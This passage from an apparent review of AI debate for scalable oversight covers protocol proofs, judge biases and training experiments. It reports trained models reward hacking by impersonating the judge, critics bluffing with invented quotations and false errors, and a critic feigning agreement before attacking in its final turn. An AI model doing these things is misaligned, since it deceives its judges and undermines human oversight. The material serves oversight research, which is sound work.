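| Majority vote, 66 of 99 studies in favour | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 each | 3.9 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | Any one of the 50 | 1 each | 50 |
| 100 steps that must all hold | Any one step | 1 each | 100 |
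| Genuine trial data, plus 66 of 99 studies in favour | The data claim, or any 17 of the 66 | 1 for the data claim, 1/17 for each study | 4.9 |

A split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

The protocol sets a limit ρ and a number of levels d in advance.

1. The defender answers the question.
2. It splits the question into subclaims and answers each one. It loses at once if these answers don't imply its answer to the question.
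3. The critic calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it is above ρ, the defender loses at once.
4. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the defender splits it in turn.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. The defender wins if its answer matches the verdict.

If the defender's first answer is wrong, some of its answers to the subclaims must be wrong too, and these wrong answers form a sensitive block. The block's weights add up to at least 1 and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so the critic picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at every level, so after d levels the person at the end sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

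The critic needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. This is much easier than finding the false ones when the argument is obfuscated. If the dishonest debater lists 1,024 subclaims that must all hold, the sensitivity is 1,024 and the debater loses at step 3. The debater could avoid this by splitting the argument in half ten times, since each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But the chance of catching the lie is then 1/2^10, or 1/1,024, so halving the argument doesn't make it any easier to check.

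### When honesty wins on each question

An honest defender wins whatever the critic does, provided the argument stays within the sensitivity limit at every level and the defender can answer all the subclaims. An honest critic has a weaker position in a single debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a lying defender may lose only one debate in 1,024.

Li and colleagues therefore repeat the debate and count a single false answer as a loss. About 3,100 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a liar in this example, and more repetitions can bring that chance as close to certainty as desired. If every split had 99 subclaims, the full argument would have 9.5 billion endpoints, so repeating the debate takes far less work than checking them all, but the judge still has to give thousands of verdicts on one question.

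With enough repetitions, honesty is a dominant strategy in the sense introduced earlier. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so good answers to other questions can't make up for a mistake on one.

Repetition makes the result sensitive to random mistakes by the judge. The theorem assumes that each question put to the judge has a fixed, correct verdict. If the judge instead wrongly rejected a true answer once in a thousand times, an honest defender would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 3,100 debates, and so losing. Developers could allow a few failures before ruling against the defender, but they would then have to distinguish the honest defender's failure rate of 0.1% from the liar's rate of about 0.2%. That takes more repetitions and an accurate estimate of how often the judge errs.

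Training on single debates would also give only a weak signal, because an honest defender wins 100% of them and a liar may win 99.9%. That difference is hard to detect among other sources of variation. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem because the rewards it guarantees are small.

### What "instance optimal" means

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. Their bound applies to each question separately, which is what "instance optimal" means. A worst-case bound would leave open the possibility that another method is faster on most questions. If every split in a d-level argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε under every possible set of verdicts needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. With ρ = 4, five levels and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 922.

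If a checker asks for far fewer judgments than this, there is some set of endpoints that it will probably never ask about, even though different verdicts on them would reverse the conclusion. The checker would usually give the same answer whichever way those verdicts went, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. This is true even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest critic to help.

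The proof treats the judge as a black box, so a protocol can ask for verdicts but cannot examine how the judge reaches them. It also assumes that every endpoint is a different question. The result does not cover judgments that follow a known mathematical rule, for which classical methods of checking proofs are much more powerful. Li and colleagues doubt that these methods could work for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by exploiting the limits of the liar's computing power. Their critic can solve the same problems as the defender but does not use that ability.

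### Does a beaten debater gain by going on?

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Block-sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The debater with the truth on its side | The prover; the estimator must give probabilities that the prover can't fault | The debater with the truth on its side |
| Equilibrium concept | Dominant strategy on each question | Stackelberg equilibrium, averaged over questions | Dominant strategy on each question, with repetition |
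| Computation needed | Enough to write out and check the whole argument | Grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims in the proof | About ρ^d debates, and more for near-certainty |
| Arguments it can reward | Short enough to write out | Stable, with few subclaims per split | Low sensitivity at every level |
| Assumption about the judge | Correct on any single step, or varying at random in a predictable way | Correct on the last subclaim | Correct and consistent on the last subclaim |

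All three protocols limit the number of moves, so a losing debater can't keep adding arguments indefinitely. The protocols differ in what that debater can gain from its remaining moves.

In doubly-efficient debate with a consistent judge, a critic facing a true argument loses whichever step it challenges, so attacking a sound step neither helps nor hurts it. If the judge's answers vary, a false challenge can win. Once the random draws have gone against the critic, it is certain to lose if it stays silent. If the last draw depends on human judgment, challenging an accurate estimate still succeeds up to one time in 50, because the raters may give an unusual set of answers. A critic trained only to win would therefore always make the challenge.

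In prover-estimator debate, a beaten prover can say "about right" and score zero for the round. Guessing against a good estimator also scores about zero on average, so the prover has no reason to prefer stopping or going on. If the argument is stable, an estimator facing an honest prover always loses by giving a false first estimate, as the drug example showed. But if it agrees at first that the drug works and only later casts doubt on the 66 studies, it can gain 0.25 in one round and lose 0.258 in the next. The net loss is only 0.008, so a small error by the prover or the judge could turn it into a gain.

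In block-sensitivity debate, a defender has a strong reason to answer truthfully at the start, because a critic can't change the result against an honest defender, who is certain to win. But a defender that has already given a false answer should keep defending it, because admitting the error means losing, while after 3,100 debates it still has a 5% chance of escaping. More repetitions reduce this chance but never eliminate it.

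Another approach removes the second debater. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge return a single AI system to an earlier state and question it again, so that its answers can't depend on questions erased by the rewind. With no opponent, nobody has an incentive to prolong a true argument with fake defeaters, and the judge doesn't have to assume that one of two debaters is honest. Like the last two debate protocols, the method works only for robust arguments, which here means arguments whose conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. It also fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

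## Do judges favour whoever speaks last or longest?

The proofs assume a judge who rules on the merits of the last claim. A judge who favours whoever spoke last, or said the most, would give a losing debater another reason to continue. Several experiments have tested for these biases, using models not trained to debate.

### The second speaker

The most direct comparison of simultaneous and sequential turns comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. Each debater made three statements of about 200 words each. In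 the sequential debates, the second debater read the first's statement before replying and also spoke last.

Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. Each model opened half of them, so a difference in skill could not favour either position. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145. It won significantly more in every pair except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. To differ from an even split at the usual 5% level, it had to win about 163 debates, or 56%, so its advantage in the other five pairs was at least six percentage points.

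Some of this may come from how sides were chosen rather than from speaking order. The first debater chose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with the debater's earlier answer, and the second took the other side. Models often switched sides to suit this description, although the real judge had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models argue more persuasively for positions they agree with, so the choice may have handicapped the first debater. Having each model open on every question doesn't remove this problem, since whoever opened still chose the side. Carro and colleagues nonetheless consider the design balanced because of this swap.

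In the sequential debates, the judge picked the same side of a given question 86% of the time, whoever was arguing, which suggests a limit on how much speaking second could help. If each side spoke second equally often, order could account for only the other 14% of verdicts, and the second debater would have won at most 64% of debates on average.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of speaking last from the benefit of reading the opponent's statement before responding in every round. It doesn't show that the last speaker misled anyone either, because the questions had no correct answers.

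An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), found a similar bias in GPT-3.5, which significantly favoured the side that spoke last, whichever labels the researchers gave the two sides. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the bias in current judges is uncertain.

Judges may instead favour whoever speaks first. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debate to identify false news stories, cites earlier evidence that language models favour the side that opens. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models debated in all six possible orders. Early in the debate, all of them expressed more right-leaning attitudes if the Republican character spoke first and more left-leaning attitudes if the Democrat did. The difference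 had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. The experiment measured the debaters' attitudes and had no judge, but it suggests that an opening advantage may fade in a longer debate.

### Human judges and the first speaker

Kovařík and Carey expected some real debates to favour the first speaker, whose opening frames the rest of the debate. The human experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* appears to support this. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, two models accused different suspects, taking three turns each. The judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 32 percentage points. Among the 72 people who judged debates without deliberately manipulative rhetoric,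 the figures were 75% and 32%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The truthful side opened in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and spoke second in "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" and "The Missing Briefcase". Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the truthful side opened, and 51% and 29% where it spoke second. The last two stories may just be harder. If order had no effect, the truthful side would still have opened in the two easiest stories one time in six. The study reports a probability below one in a thousand, but its calculation treats the judgments as independent even though they are grouped into four stories.

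### Longer statements and longer debates

The detective experiment also tested wordiness by having a model lengthen one side's arguments and rebuttals and add one supporting reason. Verdicts moved 11 points towards the longer side, with an interval from −1 to 22, so the true effect could be zero. Ordinary padding would probably do less, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The added reason may also have persuaded people on its merits.

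AI judges show a clearer preference for length. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), they favoured longer arguments even when these were worse. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debaters that wrote more got higher persuasiveness ratings. A word limit is a fairly easy fix, and both of Carro and colleagues' experiments used one.

A protocol that limits words must still set the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues found that weaker AI judges became less accurate as the number of rounds rose, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. This is more direct evidence about the effect of prolonging a debate than the word counts are. The earlier calculations, in which longer debates helped the honest side, assumed that the judge follows each refutation. A judge who loses track may gain nothing from extra rounds, or may do worse.

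Carro and colleagues report that human judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and answers the judge's questions. Judges could choose when to end a debate and probably stopped sooner on easy questions, so comparing long and short debates would mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the effect of length.

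### Accuracy without a last speaker

Carro and colleagues had found that second speakers had an advantage, so they used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiment with human and AI judges. They also swapped the order in which judges read the statements. The results therefore measure overall accuracy and don't show whether judges favour the last speaker.

The experiment divided 507 human participants among five conditions. In the main debate condition, each person read one debate in which each side made three statements of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). These percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after.

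The debates improved people's judgments, but 53 correct out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. When a separate group read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim, 58% were right, with an interval from 49% to 67%. The experiment shows that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it gives much less reason to trust a single judge's verdict.

Across the main debate condition and the one that added group discussion, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time after the debate, compared with 61% for all judges. The detective experiment found no such pattern, and its most confident judges were right less than half the time. A protocol that lets judges stop once they feel sure would therefore work better on some subjects than on others.

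The AI judges began with far more knowledge of the topics.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgments through debate while weaker AI models do not. That fairly describes the changes, but most of these models were still much more accurate than the people after the debate. The models had less to correct, probably because their training data included the facts.

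The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from mistaken beliefs, which made them more like the misinformed human judges. Debate still affected the models differently, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowering Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%.

Gemma's fall fits an earlier finding. According to Carro and colleagues, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had little benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters, and that it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

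### When the debaters may not concede

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of judges favouring persuasive arguments over correct ones. It uses 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The two models were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

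In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the alternative, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The models also wrote five turns of argument without seeing each other's. The last two columns below show GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the hardest set, taken from the test Humanity's Last Exam.

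| What the judge read | Average, all questions | Hardest set, GPT-4o and Claude | Hardest set, GLM and Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Debate | 49% | 35% | 33% |
| Independent arguments | 57% | 58% | 51% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62% | 39% | 59% |

On the hardest questions, the judge chose the right answer only about a third of the time after a debate, compared with half for random guessing between the two models' answers. It did better when the models argued independently, so letting them attack each other's answers seems to have helped the model defending the wrong one. Speaking last can't explain this, because the models wrote each round at the same time.

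The debate rules may be partly to blame. A model with the wrong answer had to keep defending it, even if its opponent's arguments would have led it to switch. Debaters in the 2025 experiment on speaking order could not concede either.

But allowing models to concede doesn't ensure that the one with the wrong answer does. Under disagreement resolution, GPT-4o moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% of its recorded decisions and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones, 25% against 21%. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so the models in effect decided the answer themselves.

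A judge who always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 65% of the time, slightly more often than with disagreement resolution, but a judge wouldn't know in advance which model that was. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. A model trained to win could refuse to change its answer, so these results don't show that developers can do without opposed rewards.

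### How much would an order effect add to the incentive?

How a last-speaker bias affects debaters' incentive to prolong a debate depends on how the bias works, which the experiments don't show. Suppose the last speaker wins 56% of evenly matched debates. The judge might weigh every argument but lean slightly towards the latest, which would raise the last speaker's odds by the same factor in every debate. Or the judge might ignore the arguments and choose the last speaker 12% of the time, and judge the rest fairly. Both produce a 56% win rate when the sides are equal. But a debater who is almost certain to lose on the arguments would gain very little from speaking last in the first case, and would win at least 12% of the time in the second.

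The next table applies both versions to a debater that would have a 10% chance of winning with an unbiased judge. It uses advantages of 56%, the lowest consistent with the five significant results, and 64%, the rough upper limit.

| Last speaker's win rate in an even debate | Beaten debater's chance if the bias shifts the odds | Beaten debater's chance if the judge sometimes ignores the arguments |
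|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 10% | 10% |
| 56% | 12% | 21% |
| 64% | 16% | 35% |

Under win-or-lose scoring, the debater should keep arguing in every case. Bias matters more when the rules penalise conceding less than losing. If losing carries a penalty of 1 and the judge is unbiased, this debater would concede if the penalty for doing so were at most 0.80. In the 56% row, that limit falls to 0.75 if the bias shifts the odds and to 0.58 if the judge sometimes ignores the arguments. With the second kind of bias, even a debater with no case wins 12% of the time by speaking last.

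A first-speaker bias would not remove the incentive either. In the detective experiment, the first speaker won about 61% of debates. If order explained all of that, and the bias changed the odds by the same factor in every debate, a second speaker who would otherwise have a 10% chance of winning would still have about a 7% chance. A preference for length would help the liar. If the 11-point effect of wordiness is real, writing more would raise a 10% chance to about 15%, provided the opponent didn't also write more.

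To measure the incentive directly, researchers would need debates in which one side has clearly lost before its final turn. They could then randomly choose whether that side gets the turn. The difference between its win rates with and without that turn would measure how much the last word helps a losing debater.

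## Do debaters trained against each other settle on honest play?

Experiments on untrained debaters show how judges react to arguments, but not which arguments debaters would learn to make once they are trained on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning through self-play, one model argues both sides of many debates. It tries several statements at the same point in a debate, and the judge's verdict determines the reward for each. The training algorithm then makes the statements that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. This procedure doesn't reward honesty itself, so the model becomes more honest only where honest statements receive higher rewards than dishonest ones.

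If honest play is only a weak equilibrium, debaters trained against each other don't settle on it. Suppose a debater in a lost position concedes with probability x and otherwise lies. Under the simplest learning rule, each training step changes its preference for conceding in proportion to x(1 − x)D, where D is the average reward for conceding minus the average reward for lying. If every lie fails, D is zero, and the debater's habits depend on chance and on how it behaved before training. If one lie in ten succeeds, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, D is −0.2 and training favours lying. The change is slow at first, because x(1 − x)D is only about −0.002 when the debater lies in 1% of lost positions, compared with −0.05 when it lies in half of them. A model that starts out honest could therefore seem stable for a long time before it begins to lie often.

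### Experiments before 2026

The debaters in the 2018 game with handwritten digits were not trained. They took turns, could not concede, and always revealed the same number of pixels, so a losing debater could not prolong the game.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early experiment with trained language models. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the rules assigned each debater the wrong answer to defend half the time. The improvement in judge accuracy suggests that judges can find the truth more easily when both sides argue better, but the experiment can't show whether debaters would choose to be honest, because they didn't choose which answer to defend.

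### Training against a weaker judge

In the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model chose its own answers. It learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The team compared this with training the solver alone on the same judge's verdicts, and with training it on the correct answers.

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. The solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments it added to its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

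| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Holds for many training steps |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, closing about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability after the peak more important. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

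The team also checked whether the debaters were still changing by matching solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier or later in training. Solvers kept improving against a given critic until training was about 40% complete, and critics improved against a given solver for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the matches showed no clear sign of cycling, in which strategies keep replacing one another without overall progress. Play seems to have roughly settled, but this doesn't prove that it reached an equilibrium, because there could be a better strategy that training never tried.

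The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic did not become more honest. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

Another test shows the same difference between the two roles. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy reached nearly the same peak as usual. With the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to mislead. That critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, though the solver's accuracy still rose. A likely reason is that the critic had an incentive to expose wrong answers, while nobody could reply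 to its false criticisms.

When the judge was weak, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy to nearly the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. But the solver, now the last speaker, began using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a reply.

All these results depended on limiting the critic's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' announcement. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to the fact that it can adapt its criticism to the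 solution, while the solver has to prepare for any criticism.

The critic's behaviour doesn't seem to come from failing to recognise correct solutions. When the team used an answer key to reward it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. This is a problem for the original hope behind debate, because even a critic with an incentive to be truthful had trouble convincing the judge.

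Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. After training, they plan to use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the aim is accurate answers. However, the same network plays both roles, so practising bluffing as the critic could affect how the model behaves elsewhere. The researchers leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

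### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, who trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

In one version, the critic spoke both before and after the solver's reply. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then to declare it wrong in its final turn. The solver had nothing to rebut when it replied, and no turn left after the attack. This is the clearest example in these experiments of a trained debater exploiting the last word. The critic could do this because agreeing with the solution did not end the debate. If agreeing had been a binding concession, the critic could not have attacked later, but it would probably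 have learned not to agree in the first place.

The results come from a single training run of each version. The researchers limited the model's responses to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words). Kenton and colleagues suspect this limit was necessary only because the model was already too good at the problems. Still, in both experiments, the solver improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge. Carro and colleagues describe preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

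Two of the rules discussed earlier address this behaviour directly: Demski's extra penalty for refuted arguments, and having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. Neither experiment used either rule.

### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could get the benefits of criticism without teaching the critic to bluff. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 replies to each criticism. A judge scored every combination. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten solutions imitates a solver trained to win, and choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms imitates a trained critic.

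The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and a smaller Qwen model as the judge, on 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, a form of reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the strongest criticisms was no better, within the margin of error, than using ordinary ones. Allowing a reply helped on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

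Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their preliminary runs with critics that did not learn did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse, so they consider it essential to train both sides. The two findings are compatible because choosing the best of ten solutions puts only mild pressure on the critic, and it treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that works on every question. A solver in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. If that explanation is right, developers will have to train the critic and find some other way to keep it honest.

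*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training either, but it tested a critic that was free to agree. Before the speeches began, the critic decided whether it agreed with the solver's solution, and it then had to keep to that position. Both debaters could win, so agreeing did not mean losing. They spoke simultaneously in each round. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, compared with letting the solver defend itself alone. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Removing the later exchange of replies made no measurable difference.

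In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the solutions less often once a critic had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, revised June 2026) describes the same research but instead links the benefit to judges above a minimum level of capability. Either way, an untrained critic that can agree without losing seems to provide a useful reward signal. Whether it would stay useful after training depends on the reward for agreeing.

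### Why did prover-estimator training fail?

*When Debate Fails* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models on the prover-estimator protocol, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of objections.

The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. At the end, a stronger AI model, used in place of a human judge, checked the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

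The two debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The estimator's penalty on each subclaim was the square of its error, so giving a true subclaim a probability of 70% led to a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09. The prover earned rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to correct answers. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator was updated every round and the prover every fifth round, so the prover had about 20 updates.

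These rewards differ from those in the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains. In this experiment, the estimator learned from the stronger model's labels for individual subclaims. That should have made its task easier, because it could learn to be accurate without having to work out how the prover would exploit its mistakes.

It still did not learn. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though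 it could read the passage.

These results show that the models failed to learn the game, not that they learned to play it dishonestly. The abstract of *When Debate Fails* makes a stronger claim, that training converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator, or to equilibria that convey no information. But the prover barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator, and an estimator that gives every subclaim a probability near 50% may just be unable to tell which are true.

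The failure could lie in the theory, the training method or the estimator. The experiment provides little evidence about the theory, whose guarantees require an estimator close to its best reply, stable splits and a reliable final verdict. None of these conditions held, and the researchers don't regard the results as a refutation. The training method may have contributed, since the prover had few updates, noisy rewards and a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

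The estimator did not improve despite direct feedback on its probabilities, so something had gone wrong before the debaters' opposing incentives could matter. Most likely, the prover's incoherent subclaims were hard for the stronger model to label consistently. Without consistent labels, the estimator couldn't learn, and the prover had no regular pattern of mistakes to exploit.

The researchers argue that the problem is structural, not just a matter of scale. But they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. They propose starting with claims that a program can check, training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training it together with the prover. If the prover still couldn't learn against an accurate estimator, the training method would be the likely cause.

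### When a winning strategy exists but nobody finds it

Even capable models trained with a sound method may not settle on honest play. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier proofs assume debaters know how the judge will respond to every argument. In training, debaters have to discover this from verdicts, so they may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists.

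In Lechner and colleagues' model, a proposer answers a series of questions and defends each answer against a responder. The debaters don't know which rule the judge uses, only a list of possible rules. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never whether the answer was true. The researchers measure success by the number of wrong answers.

They first show that minimizing worst-case losses, a natural goal for the responder, does not help it choose a strategy. In the worst case, the proposer always has an irrefutable argument, so the responder loses every round whatever it says. Every strategy, including agreeing with everything, is therefore equally good by this standard.

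A small example shows how this can ruin learning. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer can support its answer with one of two arguments. The sound argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the responder says, while the unsound one leads the judge to adopt the responder's answer. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries a new combination when it loses.

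| Proposer's choice | Result if the responder always agrees | Result if the responder always objects |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, sound argument | Wins | Wins |
| True answer, unsound argument | Wins | Loses |
| False answer, sound argument | Loses | Loses |
| False answer, unsound argument | Wins | Loses |

If the responder always agrees, the proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the false answer and the unsound argument, in which case it wins every round and never changes its answer. If the responder always objects, the proposer has to give up every combination except the right one, which it reaches after an average of 1.5 losses.

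Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the responder by regret, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. This gives the responder a reason to attack every argument that can be refuted, but no reason to stop attacking irrefutable ones, because objecting to those leaves its regret unchanged. A responder that never concedes does no harm in this example because the judge never rejects a sound argument, but judges in the mathematics experiments sometimes rejected sound arguments.

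Opposed debaters can fail even when they minimise regret. In another example, the true answer depends on the judge for only one question. Debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes make at most one, because they learn the answer to that question from a single verdict. Opposed debaters who each use an optimal strategy can be wrong half the time. Even on questions whose true answer doesn't depend on the judge, a proposer that answers correctly can lose because it has to guess which of two supporting arguments the judge will accept, so its reward is a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

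This result supports cooperation only if the debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and developers have no direct way to reward that goal.

The theory also shows that learning can be very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, some methods bring the learner's error rate down to about the share of incorrect answers in the feedback. Bad feedback can do much more damage in debate learning. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If a third of the verdicts are unreliable, the debaters may be wrong half the time, no better than guessing. More generally, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of bad verdicts times the difficulty of the original learning problem.

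These worst-case examples use very simple arguments, so they don't predict how a language model would behave, but they show that a proof about the best strategy can't establish what debaters will learn.

### Did any experiment measure prolongation?

None of the 2026 experiments directly measured whether a losing debater prolongs the debate. They all fixed the number of turns or the maximum depth, so a losing debater could use up its remaining turns but could not extend the debate beyond them.

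| Experiment | Were the debaters trained? | Could the critic concede? | Order of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but usually at the expense of its reward | Solver, critic, and in some runs a reply from the solver |
| Wells and co-authors | Yes | It could agree, but this did not end the debate | Solver, then critic; the longer version added a reply and a final criticism |
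| *When Debate Fails* | Yes | The rules gave the estimator no such move | Prover splits, estimator responds, prover chooses |
| Arcadia Alignment | No; the researchers selected the best samples | Critics usually went straight to listing flaws | Solver, critic, and in some tests a reply from the solver |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No | Yes, but only before the speeches | Simultaneous within each round |

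The closest evidence is Kenton and colleagues' observation, mentioned earlier, that the critic conceded less often as training went on. They noticed this while reading debates and did not report how often the critic conceded. They could measure it on their mathematics problems, where they know which solutions are correct, by counting how often the critic confirms a correct solution at each stage of training. They could then repeat the training with a smaller loss for conceding. If the critic kept confirming correct solutions under the new scoring rule but not under the old one, the old rule would be the cause of the decline.
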